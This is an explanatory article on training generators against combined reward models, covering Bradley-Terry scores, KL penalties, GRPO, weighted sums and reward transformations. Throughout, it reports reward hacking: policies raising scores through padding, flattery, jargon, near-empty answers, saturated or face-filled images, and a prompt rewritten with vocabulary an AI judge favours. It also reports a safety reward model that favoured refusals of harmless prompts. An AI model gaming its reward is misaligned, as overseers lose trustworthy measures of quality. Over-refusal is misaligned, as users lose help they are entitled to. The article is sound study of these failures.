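# Combining multiple reward models in preference-based training, and its effect on reward hacking

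## Reward models, training on preferences, and reward hacking

Developers of chatbots and image generators usually finish by training them on human preferences. People pick the better of two outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model can then score any output, and the original model is trained to produce outputs that score highly. Many training runs now use several such scores, called component rewards. A chatbot might have one for helpfulness and one for safety, while an image generator might have one for how good a picture looks and one for how well it matches the request. Developers usually combine component rewards in a weighted sum, multiplying each by a fixed number and adding the results.

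A reward model only approximates what people want, so a generator trained hard against it can raise its score without improving. Adding a second reward model sometimes reduces this problem, but it sometimes gives the generator something else to exploit.

### From comparisons to a score

For text, the reward model is usually itself a language model, with its final layer swapped for one that returns a single number. People rarely supply that number directly, because choosing between two answers is much easier than grading one or writing an ideal one. The standard bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

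P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. If r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.20. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.70, and the update raises B's score relative to A's.

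Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5 and the prediction at 82%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It can even differ from prompt to prompt, since every comparison is between two outputs for the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore does not mean "good", and a 3 from a safety model has no fixed relation to a 3 from a helpfulness model.

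The size of the gap between two scores reflects how reliably raters agree. If 95% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting scores are 2.9 apart; if 60% do, they are 0.4 apart. A trivial difference in formatting may therefore produce a larger gap than a serious difference in factual accuracy, because raters may agree almost unanimously about the first and split over the second.

### Training against the score

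The generator being trained is the policy, and each output that it samples during training is a rollout. The usual objective is

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is a prompt and y a rollout. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another; it is zero when the two are identical, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from outputs much like those of the starting model, and its scores are least trustworthy on outputs that look like nothing in its training data. Plenty of other restraints have come and gone, but this one was still the most popular in 2026, according to Lambert.

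Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the objective's exact solution in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book. Each output's probability under the starting model is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. When β is large, the policy stays close to the starting model. As β shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring output, however rare it was to begin with.

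Real training only approaches that solution, in small steps, and for each step it needs to know which rollouts did better than expected. Older algorithms train an extra network to supply the expectation. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath model, does without one. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

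advantage of rollout i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four rollouts score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the fourth rollout more likely and the first two less likely. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to every score, so the arbitrary zero point has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, which is convenient with one reward but causes other problems with several.

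Image generators can train in the same way. Diffusion and flow models start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as a decision, scores only the finished picture, and computes the advantage over a group of pictures for the same prompt. Flow models normally follow a fixed path from the initial noise to the picture, so the method adds randomness at every step to give the algorithm alternatives to compare. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this training loop as the generic recipe.

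### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Overoptimization is a narrower term for training past the point where further increases in measured reward come with lower true quality.

A toy case in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how both can come out of a reward that looks perfectly sensible. A generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 0.49 each and true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with a probability of 0.02 and quality of only 0.4, but it has some spurious feature that the reward model likes. The three rewards come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On ordinary outputs the reward ranks things correctly, and anyone testing it on a handful of samples would be satisfied. Its maximum, however,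 is the worst output. Putting these numbers into the exact solution above gives the following:

| KL price β | Share of the bad output | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| near 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Reward rises from each row of the table to the next. Quality also rises at first, because the policy is mostly shifting from the mediocre output to the good one, but it then collapses, and the reward values don't show where the decline begins.

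Reward hacking can occur without a collapse in performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt, and the new version contained the vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The pass rate for well-argued rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding actual defects did not change.

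Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy gets better at earning the reward even on new prompts. It goes wrong because the reward doesn't fully capture what the training was meant to improve.

The image experiments in *Flow-GRPO* show reward hacking in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on a rule-based reward for getting the number, colour and position of objects right. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without a KL penalty, but an independent image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, compared with 4.01 with it. When they instead used PickScore, a reward model built on human comparisons of images, the quality scores held up without the penalty, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different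 random seeds gave nearly identical results. The quality scores probably didn't reflect this because they overlap with what PickScore measures, and an evaluation that resembles the reward is poor at detecting reward hacking.

Reward hacking can also occur when the KL divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes a GRPO run in which the reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence over these steps was only about 0.007. The paper also reports that by the end of training, the model's answers had more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average than before, and its accuracy on a larger test set was 43 points lower.

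### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the rise and fall of true quality is expensive because each point on the curve needs new human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

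They did the optimising in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model alone, draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes most. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
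reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a is roughly the initial rate of real gain and b governs how soon exploitation overtakes it. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves turned later and peaked higher. More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started from a better place but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

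Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Optimising the proxy then partly selects outputs whose noise happens to be high, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score, but it never falls. The observed fall in the gold score must therefore have another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to proxies failing on unfamiliar outputs. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit.

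They found that the KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence. They warned that this might depend on their training settings, and the image results above point the other way, since the penalty there preserved quality at the same task reward. The experiment also can't measure any mismatch between what raters choose and what people actually want, because the gold model is itself a reward model.

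Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which supports about twice the KL divergence but only about 40% more real improvement.

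*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also found overoptimization in direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows overoptimization, but by less each time. The survey attributes the problem to compressing many human goals into a single score. Very different outputs can then earn the same reward, and training drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce, commonly resulting in padding and flattery.

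Wang and colleagues call the eventual decline "a structural guarantee", which is too strong. Wahi gives the counterexample of a proxy that is off by the same constant on every output. It still ranks all the outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Wahi also reviews theoretical work on best-of-n, which finds cases of steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors fall on the outputs that optimisation makes more likely.

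### Two reasons for using several reward models

One reason to add a reward model is to measure something the first one leaves out. Answers can differ in correctness, safety and tone, and pictures in beauty and faithfulness to the prompt. If the first reward model does not measure safety, more data on helpfulness will not fix that, but a separate safety score might.

The other reason to combine reward models is to measure the same preference more than once. A developer trains several models to predict that preference, often from the same comparisons but with different random seeds, and averages their scores. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the aim as making the policy less sensitive to the errors peculiar to any one model. The noise argument from the gold-model experiment shows how much this can help. If noise and true quality vary equally, half of any measured gain is real. Averaging four models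 with independent errors cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, which raises the real share to 80%. But if all four learned from the same data that longer answers are better, their average favours long answers as strongly as each model does. How independent the errors are in practice has to be tested by experiment.

Combining models of the same preference is different from combining models of different qualities, even though the code for both may be a single line of addition. When two models of the same preference disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement is a warning. Averaging them makes sense because they estimate the same quantity. When a beauty score and a faithfulness score disagree, they may both be right, because a picture can be lovely and show the wrong thing. These scores don't estimate a common quantity, so the weights have to set how much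 beauty to give up for how much faithfulness, in units that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undefined. Liu and colleagues describe balancing competing goals such as realism, smoothness and coherence as an unsolved problem in video generation.

Reward models used in combination often measure partly overlapping attributes. PickScore already reflects visual quality and how well a picture matches its prompt, so adding a separate beauty score partly covers a new attribute and partly counts visual quality twice.

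## What separate reward models measure

A reward model's name is a poor guide to what it measures. A "safety" model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones in its training data, which might be safety, politeness or a readiness to refuse. What it learns depends partly on the question the raters answered and partly on the information the model receives. Some component rewards score outputs against a written checklist instead of relying on raters.

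### The question behind the comparisons

The best-known image reward models learned from raters who judged pictures by different criteria. PickScore's raters chose the one of two pictures they personally preferred. Raters for HPS (Human Preference Score) ranked four pictures based on their own taste, image quality and match to the prompt. The instructions for ImageReward stressed match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and left less room for personal taste.

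Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether such wording matters. They had 47 people rank faces in sets of four and told them that all the pictures were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Even between two real photographs of roughly equal quality, people tended to favor the face they found more attractive under both instructions, but more strongly under the aesthetic one.

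The reward models share a bias toward attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues edited one facial attribute at a time in 100 portraits and recorded how the scores changed. For four of the five preference models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any of the other 39 attributes, at 0.64 for PickScore and 0.68 for one version of HPS. ImageReward was the exception, at 0.30. Its lower correlation fits the difference in instructions, but ImageReward also has different training pictures and a different underlying network, so the instructions may not be the whole cause.

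A reward model that is less biased towards attractive faces is not necessarily less biased in other ways. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising pictures for either HPS or ImageReward changed the apparent race of the people in them. After optimisation, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White.

### What image rewards see and miss

The main families of image reward differ in what they look at:

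| Family | How it scores a picture | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preference model (HPS, PickScore, ImageReward) | Predicts which picture people would choose for the prompt | Whether looks or accuracy earned the score |
| Aesthetic scorer | Predicts how appealing people would find the picture | The prompt, which it never receives |
| Similarity score (CLIPScore) | Compares numerical summaries of picture and prompt | Realism and fine details of composition |
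| Object detector | Looks for the named objects, their number and position | Colour, texture and beauty |
| Question-answering judge | Measures how likely a model is to answer "yes" to a question about the picture | Anything that no question covers |

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) rejects the aesthetic and similarity scores as measures of human preference for the reasons in the table. These scores can still be useful as component rewards, because another score may measure what they miss.

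Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, compared several families on one generator. They trained Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can write text as well as produce images, to plan a picture in words and then generate it patch by patch. The training algorithm was GRPO. They used four component rewards, alone and in averages:

- HPS, for general human preference.
- An object detector. It normally pays the share of requested objects that it finds. If the prompt specifies a position, that share counts for 40% of the reward and correct placement for 60%.
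- A question-answering model, which receives a separate question for each object, such as "a red dog?", and pays the average probability of "yes".
- A whole-prompt judge, which Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned to answer whether the picture matches the entire prompt.

They tested the results on T2I-CompBench, an automatic benchmark. Its attribute-binding scores measure whether each object has the colour, shape and texture requested for it, and its spatial score measures whether objects are positioned as described in the prompt.

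| Rewards used in training | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Visual appeal (human, 0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.353 | 0.494 | 0.206 | – |
| HPS | 0.813 | 0.605 | 0.731 | 0.238 | – |
| Detector | 0.742 | 0.514 | 0.649 | 0.304 | – |
| Question-answering | 0.817 | 0.602 | 0.731 | 0.297 | 0.22 |
| Whole-prompt judge | 0.782 | 0.564 | 0.701 | 0.330 | 1.78 |
| HPS + detector | 0.821 | 0.607 | 0.744 | 0.319 | 1.94 |
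| HPS + detector + question-answering | 0.813 | 0.585 | 0.724 | 0.338 | 2.06 |
| All four | 0.760 | 0.574 | 0.690 | 0.280 | – |

Among the single rewards, HPS did well on attributes and poorly on positions, while the detector did the reverse. The detector's reward ignores colour, so Jiang and colleagues attribute its gain on colour to more of the requested objects appearing. Averaging HPS with the detector beat both on every measure, but adding the fourth reward made the model worse than the three-reward version on every measure. The paper gives one figure per combination and doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so the small differences may be noise, but a fall from 0.338 to 0.280 on spatial relations is large for this table. The benchmark's score for relations other than position stayed between 0.301 and 0.310 whatever the reward.

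For the last column, eight graduate students ranked pictures from four of the trained models by looks alone, with three points for first place and none for last. The model trained only on question-answering scored 0.22, so it nearly always came last, despite some of the best benchmark scores. Jiang and colleagues conclude that using several rewards together prevents overfitting to one, but the study can't establish this because it left out the model trained on HPS alone. Both combinations that people liked included HPS, which may have produced the visual appeal by itself. The paper's table attributes the score of 1.78 to the whole-prompt judge, but its appendix attributes it to the detector.

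A second comparison on Janus-Pro only partly matches the first. In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) also trained with GRPO on HPS alone, and the model's spatial score rose from 0.202 to 0.301, a much larger gain than in T2I-R1. When they used direct preference optimization instead, HPS reached only 0.253, while ImageReward, from the same family, reached 0.347. The whole-prompt judge had the best spatial score of the learned rewards under both algorithms, at 0.360. The judge therefore looks fairly dependable on spatial positions, whereas the weakness of HPS varies with the training method.

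### Models of the same preference with different biases

HPS and PickScore both aim to predict which pictures people will like. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) notes that HPSv2 and PickScore both started from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Their scores diverged after each was trained on its own comparisons. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, intricate and vividly coloured pictures, while PickScore tends to do the opposite.

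Shen and colleagues used each reward model to train generators that fill in missing parts of a picture. For every prompt, they generated 16 candidates and trained the generator with the highest-scoring one as the preferred example and the lowest as the rejected one. With a generator called BrushNet, training on PickScore raised an independent rating by GPT-4 from 79.4 to 82.7, the best result of any single reward model, even though the HPSv2 score fell slightly. With a second generator, FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 gave the best result. They attribute this to BrushNet's pictures already being vivid and FLUX's being plain, so each generator gained most from a reward model with the opposite bias. A developer choosing between reward models therefore has to consider the generator's bias too.

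*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers the reverse case, in which two reward models learn from the same comparisons but use different networks. HPSv3's backbone (the large pretrained network beneath the scoring layer) is a vision-language model, which reads pictures and text. Yang and colleagues trained another reward model on the same mixture of data but took its backbone from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Their model adds a little noise to the picture, because the generator was built to process noisy images, and converts the activity of four internal layers into a score.

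DiT-Reward and HPSv3 predicted human choices almost equally well but had different effects when used as training rewards. DiT-Reward was right on 77.6% of the newest test comparisons and HPSv3 on 76.9%, and the gaps on three other test sets were between 0.2 and 1.6 points. Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against each reward model, with otherwise matched settings, and had two AI judges rate pictures for 2,048 prompts at 18 checkpoints. GPT-5's average overall rating was 7.41 for the DiT-Reward policy, 7.18 for the HPSv3 policy and 7.29 for the generator before this training. The DiT-Reward policy scored higher on visual quality, realism and detail, but the HPSv3 policy scored about 0.1 points higher on matching the prompt.

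Both runs ended in visible reward hacking at around step 1,020. In both, faces and objects became stiff and frontal, and invented details accumulated. The HPSv3 policy also drifted towards excessive saturation and contrast, with implausible colours and shapes. The DiT-Reward policy kept the overall structure of its pictures better, but it produced muted colours, unrequested faces and a weaker match to the prompt. The accuracy figures showed none of this because test comparisons contain ordinary pictures, and two reward models can agree on those while disagreeing about the unusual pictures that a policy produces later.

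Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, saw a similar drift with DiNa-LRM, another reward model with a generator as its backbone. It is a latent reward model, which scores the generator's compressed representation of a picture and doesn't need the finished picture. Late in training, the policy began adding people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none, and its pictures shifted towards an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt called for realism. DiNa-LRM also tended to score attractive pictures with small errors above plainer ones that followed the prompt exactly, so Liu and colleagues recommend pairing it with a reward that specifically measures how well the picture matches the text.

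The unrequested faces and figures are more likely to come from the reward models' backbones than from the raters. DiT-Reward and DiNa-LRM have backbones from the same generator family, and Yang and colleagues list spurious faces as a fault of DiT-Reward but not of HPSv3, which was trained on the same comparisons. Neither paper tested this explanation.

### Text rewards and models with several heads

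For text, developers commonly separate helpfulness, correctness, safety, coherence and style. They can train a separate model for each, or give one model several outputs (heads). *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for the second approach. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model has five heads, each trained to predict one of these ratings. Its scores are therefore on the same 0-to-4 scale, whereas Bradley-Terry scores are not tied to a rating scale.

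The heads inherit the limits of the ratings. The raters had no expertise in programming, so the developers filtered out prompts containing code, and the correctness head learned little about code from these data. Agreement between raters was uneven even after the team discarded about half of all annotations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Verbosity and complexity also describe an answer without judging it, so a developer who uses them as rewards has to decide whether more of either is good.

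In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extend this idea with ArmoRM, which has 19 heads trained on eight datasets. A small separate network takes the prompt as input and sets the heads' weights, which are never negative and sum to one. It can therefore put most of the weight on safety for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer, and on helpfulness for a maths problem. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary single-score model of the same size.

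ArmoRM's 19 heads are less independent than 19 separate reward models, because each head is a linear function of the same internal features, and training the heads left the backbone unchanged. If one of those features responds to a confident tone as if it were knowledge, every head that relies on it will make the same mistake. Separate models take more compute to run, but they can make different mistakes. Their scores may also be on very different scales. *reward-lens* (2026) found that the typical gap between a good and a bad answer was 4 to 10 points for Skywork, a single-score model, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

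### Checklists and AI judges

An AI judge can grade answers against written rules without human raters. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes of race, gender or sexual orientation, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model grade about 70,000 pairs of answers against each rule. People had already marked the better answer in every pair, so Li and colleagues could check how often each rule favoured the answer people had chosen.

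The rules whose ratings had higher entropy agreed with people less often. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings spread over the possible values. It is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE uses this to set the weights of a ten-headed reward model:

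weight of rule k = e^(−H_k / 2) / (sum of the same expression over all rules)

where H_k is the rule's entropy. If there were only two rules, with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, they would get 62% and 38% of the weight. On RewardBench's safety tasks the method scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks.

Evenly spread ratings can resemble random guessing, as Li and colleagues suggest, but an accurate rule can also produce them. A rule that gives 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one has an entropy of 0.69 and is never wrong. A rule that gives every answer a 1 can't rank anything, yet it has zero entropy and would receive the largest weight. The paper's theorem doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that a high-entropy rule fails to rate better answers above worse ones. The finding is best read as a pattern among these rules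 and judges. It might help developers spot unreliable rules, provided they also check for rules whose ratings hardly vary. Li and colleagues tested only the ranking of fixed answers and did not train a policy on the combined score.

The results show how a single safety score can go wrong. One part of the benchmark consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where a useful answer should outrank a refusal. A single-score model trained from a standard Llama model got 13.6% of these right but 99.3% of the prompts that called for a refusal, so it had evidently learned to favour refusals. Starting from a better reward model raised accuracy on the harmless prompts to 60.0%, and using ten equally weighted heads with the same starting model raised it to 70.4%.

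### When scores rise together and when they conflict

How much a second score adds depends on its correlation with the first. Suppose two scores, A and B, are jointly normal with equal spread, and a developer draws many outputs for a prompt and keeps the best. The figures below are percentages of the gain each score would make if the developer selected on it alone.

| Correlation of A and B | Gain in B when selecting on A | Gain in each when selecting on A + B |
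|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 94% | 98% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% |
| −0.5 | −50% | 50% |

The top row is close to the ratings that Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943. Selecting on helpfulness alone delivers nearly all the available correctness, so adding a correctness head mostly counts the same thing twice. With uncorrelated scores, adding the second reward brings gains that selecting on the first would miss, but each score improves 29% less than it could have. When the scores conflict, selecting on A alone lowers B, while selecting on the sum protects B but halves the gain in A.

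Existing text rewards don't seem to measure personalisation. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) found that people's choices between more and less personalised answers correlated little with a reward model's estimates of any of the five HelpSteer2 attributes.

Correlations also depend on who did the rating. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness in HelpSteer2's human ratings, but most of ArmoRM's 19 scores rose strongly with verbosity. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, chosen so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correlation may return during training, because the policy writes answers that differ from those in the reference dataset.

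The correlation between attributes also depends on the quality of the answers. Coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness in the original HelpSteer data, but 0.50 in HelpSteer2, which used answers from stronger models. The correlation probably fell because nearly every HelpSteer2 answer was coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. GRPO strengthens this effect because it compares only rollouts for the same prompt. If all of them get the top coherence score, the coherence head doesn't affect their ranking, whatever its correlation with helpfulness across the whole dataset.

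The trade-off in the table applies to choosing among existing outputs. Training can also make rare outputs more common, including ones that do well on both scores. In T2I-R1, training with HPS and the detector together produced better colours than HPS alone and better positions than the detector alone, so combining the rewards did not require a trade-off on the benchmark.

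## Adding scores together: weights, scales and transformations

The formula for a weighted sum of n component rewards is

R = w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + ... + wn × rn

Each r is a component reward and each w is its weight. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to one. Training maximises the average of the weighted sum R over many outputs. As *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) shows, this average equals the weighted sum of the rewards' separate averages. It therefore depends only on the policy's average score on each reward, not on whether the same outputs score well on all of them.

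### Weight times spread

Suppose a generator makes two pictures for one prompt. Picture A scores 0.33 on a preference model and 0.4 on an object detector, while picture B scores 0.29 and 1.0. With equal weights, A averages 0.365 and B averages 0.645. B scores higher because the detector's gap of 0.6 is 15 times the preference model's gap of 0.04. A would score higher only if the preference model had more than 15 times the detector's weight, which means weights of about 0.94 and 0.06. Yet a gap of 0.04 may be large for this preference model, if its scores for the prompt all lie between 0.28 and 0.34.

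Across a group of rollouts, a reward's influence on training depends on its standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO trains on a plain sum of uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Group normalisation doesn't correct this imbalance, because it divides the sum by a single number and so leaves each reward's share unchanged. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one large-scale reward accounts for about 91% of the variance of the total.

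The effect can be worse when rewards are negatively correlated. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, the smaller one has a correlation of −0.33 with the advantage. Training then favours outputs that score lower on the smaller reward, even though both rewards have the same positive weight. Lu and Jiang (2026) state the general rule in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*: after a small training step, each reward rises or falls according to the sign of its covariance with the combined score. In this example, the smaller reward starts to rise only when its weight is more than 2.5 times that of the larger one.

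The rule describes only a single step. Lu and Jiang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose to 0.50 and then fell to 0.36. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.54, so most of the decline came from combining the rewards. The covariances did not predict this, because accuracy's covariance with the summed reward was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts.

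Ichihara and colleagues show the effect of unequal spread in three language models trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was an unweighted sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and readability consistently had the larger spread in the published training curves. For a Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 for accuracy. An AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. The other two models also lost accuracy, but the judge preferred their translations to those of the original models.

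A small weight on a reward gives less protection than it seems to when rewards are normalized within each group of answers to the same problem. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and a hard problem produces four wrong answers, one of them short. The combined rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. All four answers score the same on correctness, so brevity alone determines their advantages. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would get if brevity had a weight of 0.9.

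Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested these weights on mathematics with two Qwen3 models, giving the brevity reward to any answer under 200 tokens. They measured the share of problems on which at least one of four attempts was right. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it was 48% after training on correctness alone and 20% after training on the weighted sum. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 63% and 21%, and the weighted sum had shortened the average answer to nine tokens, enough for a guess without any working.

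Developers often rescale the rewards before adding them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) describes two common ways to do this when choosing among candidates. One replaces each score with its rank. The other, min-max rescaling, stretches each reward so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. Applied to pictures A and B alone, both methods produce a tie under equal weights, whatever the size of the gaps. With more candidates, min-max rescaling keeps the relative distances between scores, but it is sensitive to outliers. Preference scores of 0.29, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.90 become 0, 0.02, 0.07 and 1, so the one outlier nearly erases the differences among the other three. Developers can also divide each reward by its own standard deviation within the group, though this can make training unstable.

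### What no choice of weights can do

Even when the rewards are on comparable scales, some outputs can never score highest under a weighted sum. Suppose a policy can produce three outputs, with reward profiles (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If the weights are w and 1 − w, the outputs score w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights give the balanced output the highest score.

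The balanced output is nonetheless Pareto optimal, meaning no other output is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The set of all such outputs is the Pareto front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the failure geometrically. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum moves that line outwards to the last available point. The line can touch any point on a front that bulges outwards, but not a point in a dent. Here the balanced output is in a dent, just inside the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

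A KL penalty weakens this effect. If the three outputs start out equally likely and the weights are equal, the exact solution for KL-penalised training gives the balanced output a probability of 23% at β = 0.1 and 0.3% at β = 0.01.

Averages can hide the loss. A policy that produces (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half has average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which beats a policy that always gives the balanced output. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) applies Pareto optimality to whole policies, as is usual in this literature, and by that standard the balanced policy isn't optimal. But if the rewards are helpfulness and safety, the mixed policy would score better on average in an evaluation report while giving every user either a dangerous answer or a useless one.

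This also limits the geometric objection that a weighted sum misses dents in the Pareto front. If a policy can mix its outputs freely, it can reach every point on the line between two attainable average scores, so the front of average scores has no dents. A real network may not be able to mix so freely. The dents that matter are among individual outputs, and finding them requires counting how many outputs are acceptable on every attribute.

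A weighted sum lets a gain in any reward compensate for a loss in any other. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a gain in helpfulness can then offset a violation of safety, legality or privacy requirements that should be non-negotiable. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, point out that the sum also gives as much credit for improving a score that is already satisfactory as for raising one that is unacceptably low.

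### The log-sigmoid transformation

One answer is to bend each reward before adding it, so that gains at the top count for less than gains at the bottom. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a particular curve from the Bradley-Terry model. For each attribute they pick a reference score for the prompt, subtract it from the output's score, and apply the logarithm of the sigmoid:

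u = log sigmoid(r(output) − r(reference))

They then add up the transformed scores. In the derivation, an output is "good" on an attribute if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an output is good is sigmoid(r(output) − r(reference)), so the transformed score u is the log of that probability. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgments are independent, the sum is the log-probability that the output is good on every attribute.

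The logarithm also fits the exact solution for KL-penalised training, which weights each output's starting probability by e^(u/β). When β = 1, this factor equals the output's probability of being good, so the solution is the distribution produced by sampling from the starting model and keeping each output with that probability.

Take two outputs with centred scores (scores minus references) of (4, −2) and (1, 1). The plain sum is 2 for both. The transformed scores are

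(4, −2): −0.02 − 2.13 = −2.15
(1, 1): −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63

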